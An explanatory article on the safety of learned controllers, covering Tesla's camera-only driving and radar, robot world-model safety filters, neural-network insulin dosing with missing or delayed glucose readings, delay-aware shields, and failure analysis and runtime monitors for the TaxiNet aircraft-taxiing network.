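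Tesla is reducing the human driver's role. Version 15 monitors the driver's attention less strictly in its faster driving profiles, according to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*. On 3 September 2026 Tesla also put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. These cars have no conventional steering wheel or pedals, so the person inside can't respond to a warning by taking over, and the car has to bring itself to a safe stop. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how Tesla certified the vehicle, but it doesn't mention visibility.

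### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports Musk's two reasons for dropping radar. He said that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He also argued that because humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to achieve a general solution.

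The first reason can be correct for a particular design. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 1 m, a radar has a typical error of 3 m, and the two errors are independent. A plain average has an error of 1.58 m, which is worse than the camera alone. If the software instead gives the camera 90% of the weight and the radar 10%, the error falls to 0.95 m, so a noisy second sensor slightly improves the estimate when the weights are suitable.

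Those weights are wrong in fog. If the camera's error grows to 30 m and the radar's stays at 3 m, the 90/10 mixture is off by about 27 m, whereas the best weights would give an error of just under 3 m. A car with radar therefore also needs to detect when a sensor has degraded. The radar helps because a large disagreement between the two sensors shows that something is wrong, as a disagreement between the two vanes would have on the Boeing 737 MAX.

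As for the second reason, human driving shows that vision is enough to drive at a human standard in most conditions, but not that it is enough in thick fog, where people also crash. Jalopnik asks why a carmaker would limit a car to human perception when it has technology that can detect more.

Tesla's evidence for its approach consists mainly of overall safety figures. It has claimed that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving, and the lawmakers asked NHTSA whether the agency had checked the statistics behind this. For version 15, Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in a measure of critical interventions, but UA.News reports that the company did not disclose the underlying data. Neither figure covers driving in fog or glare separately, or compares FSD with a similar system that also uses radar.

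Radar is physically well suited to fog and glare. A typical car radar uses waves about 4 mm long, which pass through fog with little loss because the droplets measure roughly a hundredth of a millimetre. Sunlight doesn't dazzle a radar either. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us*, a Romanian article, notes that radar can still measure distance and relative speed when the optical image is poor, but that it also produces false reflections and can misinterpret objects. Lidar measures distance directly with laser pulses, and having its own light source helps it in the dark. But fog scatters the pulses strongly because their wavelength is much shorter than a droplet, so Jalopnik goes too far in claiming the same weather resistance for lidar.

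Tesla may hold better evidence. During the first phase, it gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras, and has asked for the related tests and messages. The contents are not public, and Playtech points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow scenario, so it doesn't prove that Tesla thinks removing radar was a mistake.

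The nine crashes suggest that a car relying on cameras alone needs a dependable detector of degraded vision, and that Tesla's detector did not work well enough in those cases. They don't support either side's broader conclusion, because they don't show how many of the crashes radar would have prevented or how often FSD crashes per kilometre in fog. NHTSA has asked for data that would help answer these questions: monthly mileage in each driving mode, and the distance at which the sensors detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

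### Robot experiments with colour cameras only

Laboratory experiments can compare the same task with and without a second sensor, which the crash reports don't allow. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, made this comparison with a robot arm. Their cameras worked perfectly, but a colour image did not contain all the information the robot needed.

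The robot used a *world model*, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change those numbers. A classifier used the latent state to estimate whether the situation was safe. If the planned action looked dangerous, a safety filter replaced it with a fallback action.

Kim and colleagues explain why a learned model of this kind can fail in a way that a hand-designed one would not. If an engineer includes temperature as a state variable, the software can track uncertainty about it. A world model, however, derives its variables from the training images. If those images don't reveal temperature, the model may have no variable for it, and therefore no way to represent uncertainty about it.

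An estimation gap occurs when the observation does not show whether the system is currently in danger. In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The researchers used 180 recorded lifts to train one filter on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, which show heat. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 of its trials, while the colour-only filter lifted it in 3 of 20.

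The team also measured what fraction of the uncertainty about "safe or unsafe" an image removes, from 0 to 1. Colour images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. The gap in ordinary accuracy was much smaller, with 87% for colour and 97% for infrared. When the researchers gave safe and unsafe cases equal weight, colour fell to 63%, where guessing would score 50%. A degradation detector tested mostly on clear days could likewise have high accuracy even if it often missed degraded images.

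The colour-only filter often intervened, but its fallback action left the pan on the hotplate. In one recorded lift, its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. The researchers then trained a third model that received only colour images but had to learn to predict the infrared images as well. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The filter still could not read the temperature, so it acted earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures.

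In a **prediction gap**, the observation shows a failure after it happens but doesn't reliably show that it is coming. Here the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Colour images identified a spill almost perfectly after it occurred, but beforehand they couldn't show whether the bottle held any rice. The second model also had a touch sensor on the gripper. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused one. The model with touch made that mistake once.

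To correct this, the researchers lowered the predicted risk at which the filter steps in, aiming to let through about 12% of the movements that cause spills. The colour-only filter had to step in at a predicted risk of 2%, and the filter with touch at 24%. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, rice spilled 14% of the time with each filter. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of the pours and the colour-only filter allowed 18%.

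A stopped car hidden in fog resembles the estimation gap, and a curve after which low sun will fill the camera's view resembles the prediction gap. These are analogies, since the experiments involved two kitchen tasks, few trials and no driving. But the experiments do show that making a camera-only controller safe by adjusting only its threshold can make it too cautious. The robot with the adjusted threshold matched the spill rate of the better-equipped one by refusing 82% of harmless pours. An equally cautious car would often slow down on a clear road.

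## Missing and late glucose readings in a neural-network insulin controller

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Very low glucose can cause a seizure or a coma, and high glucose damages the heart and kidneys over years. An *automated insulin delivery* system, or artificial pancreas, is designed to keep glucose between these extremes. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, typically every five minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube. The sensor measures the quantity that the controller needs, unlike the colour camera in the hotplate experiment, which couldn't measure the temperature of the wax. But the glucose readings are always somewhat late, and sometimes they stop.

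The readings are in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The usual target range is 70 to 180, and a level below 54 is dangerously low.

### A network that imitates a written algorithm

Most systems on the market run dosing algorithms that engineers wrote, not learned controllers. *Artificial pancreas treatment for outpatients with type 1 diabetes*, a review of trials of such systems, found that most used *model predictive control*. Five used a PID controller, which calculates the dose from the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, and four used fuzzy logic, which turns a clinician's rules of thumb into numbers. Some products do adapt to their users. The iLet pump, according to ADCES (2026), the US association of diabetes educators, adjusts its background insulin over time to the wearer's daily glucose patterns. This is a kind of learning, but it does not replace the dosing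 algorithm with a trained network.

Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the person's glucose. At each reading, the algorithm predicts how glucose would change under different sequences of doses, picks the best sequence and delivers only its first dose. Five minutes later it starts again with a new reading. *Diabetes Technology* explains that a PID controller only reacts to changes in glucose, whereas a well-tuned predictive controller can compensate for some of the delay in sensing glucose and absorbing insulin. The drawback is the computation required, because the algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem for every dose.

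Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to imitate their predictive controller. The network calculates each dose in one pass, without searching through possible doses. The team calls its test the first clinical trial of an artificial pancreas in which an extensively trained neural network delivered the insulin (University of Virginia, *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*, 2024).

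According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, fifteen adults who already used a marketed system stayed at a supervised hotel and spent 18 hours on the network and 18 hours on the original controller, in random order. Both sessions had the same meals, activities, pump and type of sensor. Glucose stayed in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, while the network needed a sixth of the computation. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a later review, reports that glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original, or about 20 minutes per session in each case.

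These results show that the network can copy the controller under ordinary conditions. The trial was too small to test formally whether the network was as good as the original controller. Time in range is also a poor measure of how missing readings affect control, because a 20-minute gap takes up less than 2% of an 18-hour session.

The follow-up, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Pryor et al., 2025), tested the method at home in six adults, comparing a week on a smaller network with a week of usual care. Time in range was 66.4% with the network and 63.3% with usual care, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with the network and 0.9% with usual care. With only six people, neither difference means much. On most days, participants didn't have to tell the system about meals, although most marketed systems require this.

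*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a dose-by-dose comparison of the new network with the original algorithm. On recorded data, 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the algorithm's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70. The network occupied 11 Kb, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the previous version.

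That is close agreement where overdosing would be most dangerous. For the rest of the range, the bound is looser than it seems, because it applies to single doses and errors can add up over a day. With a dose every five minutes, there are 288 doses a day, so about three a day may differ by more than 0.0317 units. If the errors in the other doses all reached that limit in the same direction, they would add up to 9 units a day, more than a third of the background insulin of somebody who needs one unit an hour. Nothing suggests that they do, and feedback would correct some of the excess. The comparison also covers only the kinds of readings in the recordings.

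Engineers can check a network that imitates a dosing algorithm by running the original algorithm on the same input and comparing the results. They can't do this for a network that learns its doses from their consequences, because no written rule gives the correct dose. For example, a University of Virginia trial with a planned 16 adults, listed in Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, added early mealtime doses from a system trained by reinforcement learning.

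### What the pump should do when readings stop

Glucose readings go missing often enough to matter. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a 12-day outpatient trial with 36 adults in which the automated system was operational 90.2% of the time. The remaining 9.8% is about 2.4 hours a day, though this includes outages of every kind, not just missing readings.

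When readings stop arriving, the simplest response is to keep using the last one. Suppose that reading is 180 mg/dL, the controller responds to it with an extra 0.2 units of insulin every five minutes, and one unit eventually lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL. In a two-hour gap, the pump delivers 24 such doses, or 4.8 units, enough to lower glucose by 192 mg/dL. The person would need emergency treatment long before it fell that far. A controller that tracks the insulin it has already given would stop much earlier. A steering controller can fail in the same way when its lane sensor freezes.

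Extrapolation extends the recent trend in a straight line. If the last two readings, taken five minutes apart, were 160 and 150 mg/dL, glucose was falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. Ten minutes after the last reading, the estimate is 130, which is probably close. After an hour it is 30, although the real level may have flattened out long before. Extrapolation is therefore useful for one or two missed readings but misleading after that.

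The third approach changes insulin delivery instead of estimating glucose. Lu, Koay and Mayo's *In Silico Comparison of Continuous Glucose Monitor Failure Mode Strategies* notes that the default may be to switch the pump off or return to a preset background rate. Glucose can climb very high if the pump is off during a meal, but a pump that keeps running can cause a severe low, which is the more immediate danger.

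One study tested five strategies for handling missing glucose readings on ten virtual adults, using an open-source version of a simulator that US regulators accept for preclinical tests. It simulated each adult for 100 days per strategy, with sensor gaps of half an hour to five hours. The controller used fuzzy logic, so the results apply to the fallback strategies and not to how a neural network itself would respond to the gaps.

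| Insulin during the gap | Outcome in simulation |
|---|---|
| None | among the best two at avoiding dangerously low glucose |
| Average dose of the past hour | high median time in range, but more low glucose and poor results for some patients |
| Half that average | steadier across patients than the full average |
| A random dose from the past hour | similar to the full average, and the least stable |
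| Half the average, or none if the last reading was below 72 | with "none", best at avoiding dangerous lows, and the steadiest time in range |

The strategies in the second and fourth rows have high medians but do very badly in some cases. Under one of them, time in range fell below 10% for one virtual patient. Lu and colleagues prefer the combined rule in the last row because a designer who chose by the median would pick a strategy that fails badly for at least one patient.

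Lu and colleagues used pessimistic gaps, averaging 4.8 hours a day. They took that figure from a guideline on the minimum sensor coverage doctors need for their statistics, not from measurements of how often sensors fail. Their rule also has a weakness, since it uses the last reading without its trend. A reading of 90 mg/dL passes the test even if glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute. Six minutes later, glucose would be at 72 mg/dL and the pump would still be delivering half-doses. Lu and colleagues offer the rule as a baseline for more sophisticated methods and call for tests with other controllers and with virtual children and adolescents.

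An attacker with a radio transmitter can cause the same gap by jamming the wireless link between sensor and controller. The fallback only has to be safe until readings resume, so it doesn't need to identify the cause.

### Why the network needs each reading's age

A network that receives only a glucose reading of 100 mg/dL gives the same dose whether the reading is one minute or twenty minutes old. Suppose glucose can change by at most 3 mg/dL a minute. If the reading is one minute old, the current level is between 97 and 103. If it is twenty minutes old, the level could be anywhere between 40 and 160, and the patient could need sugar or insulin. Adding the reading's age as a second input lets the network treat the two cases differently.

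Bista recommends giving the network a validity flag as well as the reading's age. The flag matters when software fills a gap with a placeholder, such as zero or the last value repeated. A glucose of zero is impossible in a living person and far outside the training data, but a repeated value looks normal. If the flag is 1 for a real reading and 0 for a placeholder, the network can learn to disregard both kinds of placeholder.

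The network can learn how to use a reading's age and validity flag only from training examples with missing or late readings. If every example has a fresh, valid reading, the age and flag hardly vary, so training can't determine how to weigh them.

A network trained to imitate an existing controller can learn unsafe doses if developers hide some readings from the network while the controller still receives them. Suppose the true glucose level during a gap is equally likely to be 60 or 200, and the controller gives no insulin at 60 and one unit at 200. A network that minimises its average squared error learns to give half a unit in both cases. At 60, half a unit lowers glucose by 20, to 40, which is dangerous even though both of the controller's doses were safe. The developers should instead have the controller work from the same incomplete data, or have ordinary code switch to a fallback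 once the reading passes a certain age.

That code also needs a reliable clock. If frozen software keeps sending the last reading with a new time stamp, the reading's age stays near zero and its flag stays at 1, so only a check for stuck values can detect the fault.

### Sensors that read falsely low

Neither the age nor the flag helps when a reading is recent and appears valid but is wrong. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration issued a notice about glucose sensors that read falsely low. Pressure on a sensor, for example when the wearer sleeps on it, can also make it read low temporarily.

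In a closed loop, a falsely low reading causes the controller to withhold insulin. If the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too low, a controller aiming for 110 reduces the dose until the reading is 110 and the real level is 170. With an error of 100, the real level settles at 210, outside the target range, while the display still shows 110. The crooked camera made the car settle half a metre off-centre in the same way.

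The worse case is a sensor that reads low regardless of the real glucose level. If it shows 55 for hours, a controller that suspends insulin below 70 keeps it suspended the whole time, and the real level does not settle at a new value. Without insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can within hours develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The wearer may raise their glucose further by eating sugar to treat the false low.

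Most safeguards in these systems are meant to prevent low glucose, usually by stopping the pump. Here, stopping the pump is the harmful action, so such a safeguard allows or even triggers it. A range check also accepts the reading, since 55 is a possible value. An independent measurement, in practice a fingertip blood test on a separate meter, exposes the error. The system could also raise an alarm when glucose appears to stay low long after insulin has stopped, because the level should normally rise.

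### Late readings and the insulin already given

Glucose sensors measure the fluid between cells, where glucose levels lag behind those in the blood. If the lag is 10 minutes and glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute, the sensor reads 100 when blood glucose is 70. About five minutes later, blood glucose passes the dangerous level of 54 while the display shows 84. An alarm set to 70 sounds about five minutes after that, when blood glucose is 40.

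A controller can correct for a late reading by extrapolating the recent trend, as long as that trend continues. If glucose was falling but has started to rise because the wearer drank juice, the same correction makes the estimate worse.

Insulin also takes hours to act fully, and *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) lists delayed absorption and rapid changes after meals among the limits on these systems' performance. A system without meal announcements also has to detect the meal first. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (2023), Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues tested a neural-network meal detector in patients. It detected 83.3% of meals and took 25.9 minutes on average. In that time, glucose rising by 2 mg/dL a minute goes up by about 50 mg/dL.

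Delay changes what a controller has to know. Write the delay as d steps, so that at time t the latest state to arrive is s_{t−d}. Since then the controller has taken d actions, and their effects do not show in that state. To predict the present, it needs all of them:

z_t = (s_{t−d}, a_{t−d}, …, a_{t−1})

Researchers call z_t the *augmented state*. Alves Neto describes how it turns a delayed problem into one that standard reinforcement learning can handle. His formula also includes the current state s_t, which a controller with delayed readings doesn't have, so the version here starts with the last state that arrived.

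The number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay. With |S| possible states, |A| possible actions and a delay of d readings, there are |S| · |A|^d augmented states. If glucose from 40 to 400 mg/dL is divided into 72 bands of 5 mg/dL and there are five possible dose sizes, there are 72 states without delay. A delay of two readings, or ten minutes, gives 72 · 5² = 1,800, and a delay of six readings, or half an hour, gives 72 · 5⁶ = 1,125,000.

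Even this is an undercount, because insulin from before the last reading is still acting. If each dose works for four hours, the controller's input has to include 48 past doses, which makes about 3.6 × 10³³ possible histories before counting the different glucose readings. No training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them.

Engineers avoid this with a quantity called *insulin on board* (IOB), the amount of past insulin that has yet to act. If a constant fraction λ of it remains after each step, then

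IOB_{t+1} = λ · (IOB_t + a_t)

The controller keeps a running total of insulin on board (IOB), adding each dose and reducing the total at every step, so it doesn't need a list of separate doses. Dividing IOB into 100 bands and glucose into 72 gives 7,200 cases.

Suppose a glucose reading of 180 is ten minutes old. When it was taken, 1.5 units of insulin above the background dose were on board, and the pump has given another 0.5 since. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 and nothing else changes, the level will end at 180 − 40 · 2 = 100 without any more insulin. A controller that used only the reading and aimed for 100 would give another 2 units, and the level would head for 20.

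The summary loses information about timing. Half a unit delivered a minute ago and the half unit remaining from a larger dose two hours ago both count as 0.5, but they will act at different times. The body also doesn't absorb a constant fraction of the remaining insulin in each time step. The number is therefore a good guide to how far glucose will still fall, but a weaker guide to when.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control*, tested a predictive controller on 100 virtual patients, simulating errors in both the sensor and the pump, and found a high risk of low glucose. After they added an insulin-on-board (IOB) calculator and a setting that adapts how cautiously the controller doses, the risk was low and time in range was 86.0%. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much each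 contributed.

IOB also depends on the pump having delivered what the controller ordered. If the tube under the skin blocks, IOB includes insulin that never reached the body, so the controller holds back further doses. Wearing the tube and its needle, the *infusion set*, for longer than usual might make such faults more frequent. In *Real-World safety, patient-reported outcomes, and glycemic metrics*, 65 adults with a marketed system switched to sets designed to be worn for up to seven days, and average wear rose from 3.6 to 6.1 days. Time in range fell from 80% to 78%, and nobody had a severe low or ketoacidosis. This is reassuring for sets made for longer wear, but the study had no control group and didn't test ordinary sets worn past their limit.

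### How reinforcement learning handles delay

Alves Neto sorts the methods for delayed control into five families, and the augmented state belongs to the first. It suits delays that are constant or have a known maximum, but the input grows with every step of delay, so training needs more data. Some newer methods compress the history into a shorter code.

The second family gives the network a memory. A *recurrent* network keeps a hidden state h_t and updates it at each step from the previous hidden state, the latest observation and the last action:

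h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1})

The network chooses its action from the hidden state h_t, so the designer doesn't have to fix the length of the history in advance. Such networks have coped with observations that flicker on and off, which makes them attractive for missing readings as well as late ones. However, they are harder to train, because a reward may depend on an event many steps earlier and the learning signal fades or becomes noisy as it passes back through those steps. Results can also change with details such as how training initialises the hidden state.

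A recurrent network could in principle learn something like IOB from the record of doses, but there is little reason to make it do so here, since one line of arithmetic calculates IOB and an engineer can check the result. The network's memory is more useful for patterns with no known formula, such as the early signs of a meal.

Predictor-based methods estimate the current state from the delayed one and act on the estimate, as predictive insulin controllers have long done. Robust training exposes the policy to many different delays so that it doesn't depend on a single value. Methods in the last family put explicit safety constraints on the policy. Alves Neto lists large delays and proofs of stability among the open problems. A policy that performs well in training with a ten-minute delay therefore has no general guarantee of stability at that delay, let alone at thirty minutes.

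### A safety check that allows for delay

Like the safety filter on the robot arm, a *shield* blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Its designer works out in advance which actions are safe in which states, so the shield doesn't rely on the network being right. Some insulin systems already have something similar. For example, one predictive design in the review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* has a separate health monitoring system as an additional safeguard.

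Without delay, a shield looks up the current state and allows the actions that are safe there. With delay, the current state is unknown. The shield has to start from the last state that arrived and work out every state the system could have reached since, given the actions taken. If B_t is that set, the rule is:

allow action a only if a is safe in every state in B_t

The set usually grows with the delay, and the list of allowed actions can only shrink as it does.

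Take a shield that must keep glucose at or above 70. Assume that no earlier insulin is on board, that one unit lowers glucose by 40, and that other causes, such as exercise, can lower it by up to 3 mg/dL a minute. For a reading x that is τ minutes old, the shield allows a dose of u units if

x − 3τ − 40u ≥ 70

With a reading of 150, the limits are:

| Age of the reading | Lowest level possible now | Largest dose allowed |
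|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 150 | 2 units |
| 10 min | 120 | 1.25 units |
| 20 min | 90 | 0.5 units |
| 30 min | 60 | none |

An ordinary shield would allow 2 units in every row. If the true level has fallen to 120, a 2-unit dose would lower it to 40. The calculation leaves out any further fall from exercise after the dose, so a real shield would need a larger margin.

The table handles missing and late readings the same way, because a gap is a delay that keeps growing. The resulting fallback is much like the ones in the simulation study, with less insulin at first and none later, but its timing depends on the last reading and its age. The shield stops all insulin after ten minutes if the last reading was 100, and after an hour if it was 250.

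A bound on only one side of the glucose level isn't enough for long gaps between readings. After many hours, glucose could be low, making any insulin dangerous, or so high that withholding insulin is dangerous. No single action is safe in both cases. A car can face the same problem when it gets a delayed view of a pedestrian who may have stepped to either side. A delay-aware shield therefore has to look ahead and keep the system out of situations where no action is safe for every possibility. The car has to brake earlier, and the insulin system has to request a fingertip test while there is still time.

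Cano Córdoba (2025) develops shields of this kind in *Towards Responsible AI*. He treats the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings. The controller sees its opponent's moves only after a delay, and the shield must have a winning response to all of them. When a blocked action has several safe replacements, the shield can choose the one that leaves the system most controllable or most robust. He tested the shields in a grid world, where an agent moves from square to square, and in the CARLA driving simulator, where shields had to prevent collisions with other road users.

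The approach depends on the delay having a known maximum and on the model including every way the system can change. A simulator meets both conditions because its programmer sets them. In a patient, the figure of 3 mg/dL a minute is an assumption that may fail during illness or hard exercise. If the designer raises the figure to be safe, the shield blocks more of the insulin that the person needs. At 5 mg/dL a minute, the shield blocks all insulin 16 minutes after the reading of 150 instead of 27, so two or three missed readings are enough to stop the pump.

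## Distribution shift in a camera system that steers aircraft on the ground

A shield can use the age of a late glucose reading to bound how far the true level may have moved. A camera image provides no equivalent bound on the error in a network's estimate. Even when the image is recent and sharp, the estimate can be badly wrong because the scene differs from those in the training data, which is the distribution shift described earlier.

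Much of the research on this problem uses TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. A camera on an aircraft's right wing faces forward along the runway. From each image, a neural network estimates the *cross-track error* p, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the *heading error* θ, the angle between its nose and the centreline in degrees. A hand-written rule then steers the aircraft. In the version that Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, examined, the aircraft rolls at 5 m/s and the rule is

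u = tan(−0.74 · p̂ − 0.44 · θ̂)

where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates and u is the rate of turn. For small angles, each degree in the bracket turns the aircraft by about one degree per second.

The main studies, from 2020 to 2024, tested several research prototypes of the network in the flight simulator X-Plane. The failure rates therefore apply to those prototypes, not to what engineers could build in 2026.

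### Searching for failures in a simulator

Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) looked for conditions in which it failed to do so. Their software chose the aircraft's starting position and angle, the time of day, the cloud type and the amount of rain, then simulated 30 seconds of taxiing. The aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline and point up to 30° away from it, so they gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and required it to stay there afterwards.

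In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Many runs started from harder positions than those in ordinary taxiing, so these figures are not an accident rate. The researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, which showed that the steering rule was sound and the errors came from the network.

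The researchers plotted the results against each condition and found several causes. TaxiNet did badly in dim early-morning light. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 m along, where a second runway crosses the first and interrupts the painted lines. Under a clear sky, it performed poorly at two or three in the afternoon but well at noon, when the light was brightest. In the images, the aircraft's own shadow appeared shortly after noon and moved across the picture during the afternoon. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon failures disappeared.

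They then retrained the network on the same number of images from a wide range of conditions. It met the requirement in 82% of runs, and its performance no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds. A version trained with more images of the crossing reached 86% and left the runway in only 0.5% of runs, but it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, adding images of the crossing to an existing training set reduced the success rate from 82% to 73%. Fixing one known gap can create errors elsewhere, so the whole system has to be tested again after each repair.

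### Mapping the unsafe starting positions

Random runs leave gaps between the conditions they test. *Reachability analysis* instead computes the *backward reachable tube*, which is the full set of starting states from which a system will fail within a given time. Chakraborty and Bansal computed this tube for TaxiNet on a runway whose edges lie 10 m from the centreline.

The calculation begins with a margin for each state x, namely the distance left to the edge:

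l(x) = 10 − |p|

V(x) is the smallest margin the aircraft will have at any time after starting from x. If its distance from the centreline goes from 4 m to 7 m to 9 m and back to 6 m, the margins are 6, 3, 1 and 4 m, so V is 1 m and the start is safe. If V is zero or less, the aircraft leaves the runway and the starting state is in the tube.

Simulating a complete run from every state would be slow, so the method works backwards in time. In simplified form, the value over k steps is

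V_k(x) = min( l(x), V_{k−1}(x′) )

where x′ is the state one step after x, and V_0 is just l. Each round of the calculation reuses the values from the previous round. The only thing it needs from the network is the steering command at each state, and it needs that only once.

Chakraborty and Bansal divided offset, distance along the runway and heading into 101 values each, which makes about a million states. For every state, the simulator drew the image the wing camera would take, and the network and steering rule turned it into a command. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, while running a full simulation from every state would have taken an estimated 67.5 days.

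That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. A random search needed 145 runs on average to find the rarest failure described, which takes less than 15 minutes at six seconds a run. Unlike random search, the tube shows the size and boundaries of each unsafe region. It is still an approximation, with grid points 22 cm apart across the runway and 1.5 m apart along it, so it can miss a smaller unsafe region. It also covers only the runway and lighting that the simulator displayed.

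Some starts are unsafe even with perfect estimates, for example when the aircraft is close to the edge and points outwards. The researchers therefore computed a second tube for an ideal network. The difference between the two tubes is the set of starts that are unsafe because of the real network's errors. This set was largest near the edges, where the camera captures little of the runway. It was also larger to the right of the centreline than to the left, because the camera is on the right wing and captures less of the runway from that side.

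### A painted marking and a test of its effect

In the morning, the tube was unusually large for aircraft that started 110 m along the runway, on the right-hand side. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from that region and found from the images that the network was responding to a painted strip at the side of the runway as if it were the centreline. The aircraft followed the strip off the runway.

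To test this explanation, they covered the marking in the images with a patch the colour of the runway surface. The aircraft then taxied successfully from the same start. They also blended the bright morning marking, in varying proportions, into the night-time image of the scene, where the marking is too dark to see. The network's error in p shrank as the marking got darker. Because only the marking changed between these images, the test is stronger evidence of its effect than an association between markings and failures would be.

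So the aircraft did better at night from this starting point. A monitor that rejects dark images would have stopped the aircraft on the successful night run and let it continue on the failed morning run. Elsewhere, the aircraft did worse at night, as expected. From a start 190 m along the runway near the left edge, the network could not detect the centreline in the dark, and the aircraft left the runway.

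The same kind of test worked on an indoor wheeled robot that drove into one wall. When the researchers recoloured that wall in the image to match another, the network steered the robot along the floor instead.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal later replaced the grid with a neural network that learns V for different times of day and cloud conditions (*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, 2024). The aircraft's shadow made little difference to their version of TaxiNet, although it was a main cause of failure in the version that Fremont and colleagues tested. Clouds also made little difference, which they attribute to a processing step that averages neighbouring pixels before the network receives the image. Two networks trained for the same task can therefore fail in different conditions, so engineers can't reuse one network's list of dangerous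 conditions for the other.

### Why the size of the error is a poor warning

Under the steering rule, if the network overstates p by 4 m in a single image, the rate of turn changes by about 3° per second. At 33 images a second, the next image arrives 0.03 seconds later. By then the heading has changed by about 0.1°, and the controller corrects it using the images that follow.

Suppose that the heading estimate is too high by a steady 5°. The aircraft stops turning when the bracketed expression in the steering rule equals zero. If the aircraft is running parallel to the centreline, this happens at p = −0.44 · 5 / 0.74, or about 3 m to one side. The error therefore keeps the aircraft at twice the distance from the centreline that Boeing allows.

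Whether a network error leads to failure also depends on the aircraft's position. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) compared the states in which the network's error exceeded a threshold with the states in the reachable tube. The aircraft returned to the centreline from one region despite a large error, and ran off the runway from another where the error was below the threshold. Changing the threshold did not remove the mismatch.

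A common alternative is to train several networks and raise an alarm when they disagree. Gupta and colleagues trained five networks. All five agreed on a wrong answer in some unsafe states, and they disagreed in some safe states near the middle of the runway.

Their own monitor was a network trained to predict whether the aircraft would leave the runway. They computed tubes for three runways, two times of day and two cloud conditions, and used them to label 240,000 images according to whether the aircraft would leave the runway from the place where the image was taken. They then tested the monitor at those three airports and two others in late-afternoon light, which was absent from its training images. It detected between 90% and 97% of the unsafe images, depending on the airport and the clouds. Most of the mistakes were close to the boundary of the tube, where two nearly identical images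 can have opposite outcomes. The monitor also did poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which its training images did not include, so distribution shift can cause errors in a learned monitor as well as in the network it monitors.

### Three kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors for learned components by the problem each is meant to detect.

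An *operational design domain monitor* checks whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. For a system that finds the runway during landing, the monitor might compare the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach path. It normally applies written rules to readings from other sensors, such as satellite positioning, so engineers can verify it by conventional means. It can't detect failures that happen within the permitted conditions.

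An *out-of-distribution monitor* checks whether an input resembles the training data. It uses only the input, so it rejects an unfamiliar image even if the network would have handled it correctly.

An *out-of-model-scope monitor* is meant to detect inputs that a particular network gets wrong, whether or not they are familiar. It usually checks the network's internal values, its stated confidence, or the consistency of its answers over time. Many published methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs are monitors of this kind, because they use the network's internal values and can't distinguish an unusual image from an ordinary one that the network misreads.

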